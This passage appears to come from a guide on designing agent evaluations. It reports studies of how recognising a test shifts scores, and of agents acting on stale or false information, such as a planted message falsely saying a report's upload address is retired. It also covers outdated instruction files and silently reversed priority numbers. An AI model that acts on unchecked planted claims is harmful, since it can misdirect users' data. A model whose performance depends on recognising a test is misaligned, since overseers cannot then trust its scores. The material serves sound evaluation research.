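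A designer can also measure how recognizing the test affects an agent's score. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested agents on classic psychology experiments, naming the experiment in some prompts and presenting it as a routine exercise in others. It used both framings with textbook material and with invented material of the same structure. A designer could similarly introduce the same inverted level as "a game with tricks" in some prompts and as an ordinary game in others. A large difference in scores would show that success depends partly on knowing what kind of test it is.

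### Stale and wrong information in real software

Real interfaces seldom label poison as water, but some reverse a meaning. Xu and colleagues point out that priority 1 is the highest in some tools for the to-do app Todoist and the lowest in others. More often, information is out of date or wrong.

Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, tested agents on 55 workplace tasks of this kind. In one example, the user asks the agent to upload a report to an address, and an outside message contains the false claim that the address is no longer in use. The agents could always check the claim, but they acted on it in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83%). The rate ranged from 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in another harness, OpenClaw.

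This is good evidence that agents can act on plausible claims without checking them, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work. Sheng and colleagues describe the tasks as stress tests, and their software used the results of each round to guide the next, which may have made later tasks harder. Every run included a misleading claim, so the results don't show how the same agents would have done with accurate information or none. The 3,850 runs also come from only 11 basic scenarios, so they are much less informative than the same number of independent tests would be.

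Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) made those comparisons in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects and gave coding agents the outdated line, a corrected line or no line, with the same code and tasks. The agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but they fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly a third more tool calls with the outdated command than with the corrected one, or about two more per run, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown.

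The agents recovered because the old path no longer existed, and they eventually noticed that no tests had run. Xu and colleagues studied changes that produce no error. Their agents completed a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail service. The service then changed without notice, for example by reversing its priority numbers. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with up-to-date experience and 23% for agents with outdated experience.

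These three groups resemble the neutral, aligned and inverted versions, except that the false expectation comes from the agent's own experience. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each change helped more, but took more than twice as many model calls.

Xu and colleagues also found that the problem mostly disappeared when they wrote the agent's earlier history themselves and included a single checking step, because agents copied the check. A worked example in the prompt should therefore leave out any such step, or the agent may test the "grass" only because it is copying the example.
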